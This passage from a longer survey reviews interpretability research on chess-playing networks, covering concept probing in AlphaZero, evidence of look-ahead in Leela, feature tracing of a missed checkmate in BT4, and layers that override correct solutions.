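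Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input planes, even though the activations contain no information about the position that the planes lack. McGrath and colleagues compare this with an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to read. AlphaZero's layers seem to do the reverse of encryption, turning relations spread over many planes into quantities that a weighted sum can recover.

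They also probed the network throughout its training and tried to predict its value estimate from human concepts. Early on, the best predictor was material, meaning the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. The researchers stress that these results show only correlation.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did not start from known concepts but searched AlphaZero for ones that chess players may not have. They did not use saliency maps, partly because these generally suit continuous inputs and most of AlphaZero's are binary. Instead, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations at step $t$ of a preferred and a rejected line. They looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries that scores the preferred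 line at least as high at every step:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t$$

Fewer than 2% of these vectors passed both of the researchers' filters. The first kept a vector only if its example positions could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to find the final version's moves in other examples, which eliminated 97.6%. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe those vectors consistently better than activations from human games did.

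Four top grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and all four became better at finding such moves. In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. People can therefore learn from an opaque direction in a network without having a name for it. The study is small, though, and the grandmasters may have understood the moves in their own terms, which may not match the computation that produced them.

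### Looking ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues asked whether a chess network works out future moves even when it plays without a search. Their version of Leela is a 15-layer transformer trained to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each square. To score a move, it uses only the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the researchers guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

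In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about the rook's move stored at h4. They tested this with an activation intervention:

1. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network fails.
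2. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different legal position, for example by adding a pawn, in which the original solution no longer works. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preference but hardly affected the smaller network's, because such changes are more likely to matter only to a player that looks ahead.
3. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
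4. They measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The square the researchers had altered and the square where the first move lands were also bound to matter. Of the remaining 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

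They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the landing square of the future move to that of the present one. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the future move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

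Together, these tests are good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but only in one kind of position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela compares several lines of play, and they did not work out the full algorithm.

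### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the computation through an entire network. They used BT4, a stronger Leela network trained on self-play games with tree search. They trained a sparse model to imitate the computation of each part of each layer. Each model has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. Unlike sparse autoencoders, these models also approximate the steps from one set of activations to the next.

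The researchers checked some of the features against chess rules. One feature was active on squares with an opposing knight and nowhere else. Tactical features were less exact. For example, a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give check was correct 64.5% of the time.

Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 slightly prefers a pawn capture. They removed White's pawn on g2 from the board. In a separate test, they left the board alone and switched off the feature that detects this pawn:

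| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A map based on removing pieces would mark the g2 pawn as very important, which would puzzle most readers because the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. Tracing the features suggests that the pawn matters to the network because it guards White's queen on h3. Switching off the pawn's feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and that later feature is usually stronger when the queen is protected. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalued its defensive position and became less sensitive to an immediate win.

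This is more informative than a map, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 63 for removing the pawn. Removing the pawn is also a fat-hand intervention, because it leaves the queen unguarded and may make the other moves worse. It lowered the logits of the two alternatives by 4.55 and 3.37 and raised the checkmate's by 1.55. Much of its effect was therefore on the alternatives, since the checkmate's probability would have risen to about 70% even if its own logit had stayed the same.

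The checkmate works because Black's rook does not defend h7. In another intervention, the researchers used a feature that represents the squares an opposing rook defends along its row. When they copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended it, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. They also traced BT4's computation for the knight sacrifice on g6 and found active features for the rook's later move to h4, which fits what Jenner and colleagues found in an older network.

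BT4 solves 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, so the missed checkmate is an unusual case. A pathway found in one setting also may not carry over to another. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that learned to imitate human players and receives a skill rating as part of its input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered. With the weights fixed, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average 0.88 layers deeper for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen together. The average also moved deeper for the other kinds of move tested, including blunders.

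### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. They adapted the logit lens to read a full set of move probabilities after every layer. Playing strength rose with depth, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 at the next-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output. In what the researchers call forgotten puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not at the output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

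The earlier tests also found evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. The landing square of the future move and the single attention connection still had an unusually large influence. A probe could predict the landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network had and used information about the winning continuation, even though it played a different move.

The rejected solutions had something in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To see how this preference develops, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer $\ell$ would change a concept $c$, such as the safety of the player's own king:

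$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. The researchers attribute this to learned priors, meaning general preferences that suit most training positions.

They then pushed the activations in a late layer in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

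This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it does not show that the push only uncovered solutions the network had already found. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The push may make the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices.

The training objective does not seem to be at fault. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average, so training would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it preferred.

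Lin's missed checkmate may be the same kind of failure in a different network. Lin and colleagues can name features that contributed to it, but the one they link to protecting the queen explains little of the pawn's effect. Sandmann and colleagues have thousands of examples but no detailed account of the mechanism. They know roughly where to look, because the network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before its last feed-forward part. A useful next step would be to trace the features in that part and switch off those that favour the safe move. If this restored the forgotten solutions without making the network more aggressive elsewhere, it would identify the override much more precisely.

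To predict Leela's move, a researcher therefore has to find the look-ahead and also learn what competes with it and how strongly. In Sokoban, changing the stored plan usually changed what the agent did, but in Leela a correct continuation can influence the computation and still be outweighed by a general preference for safety.
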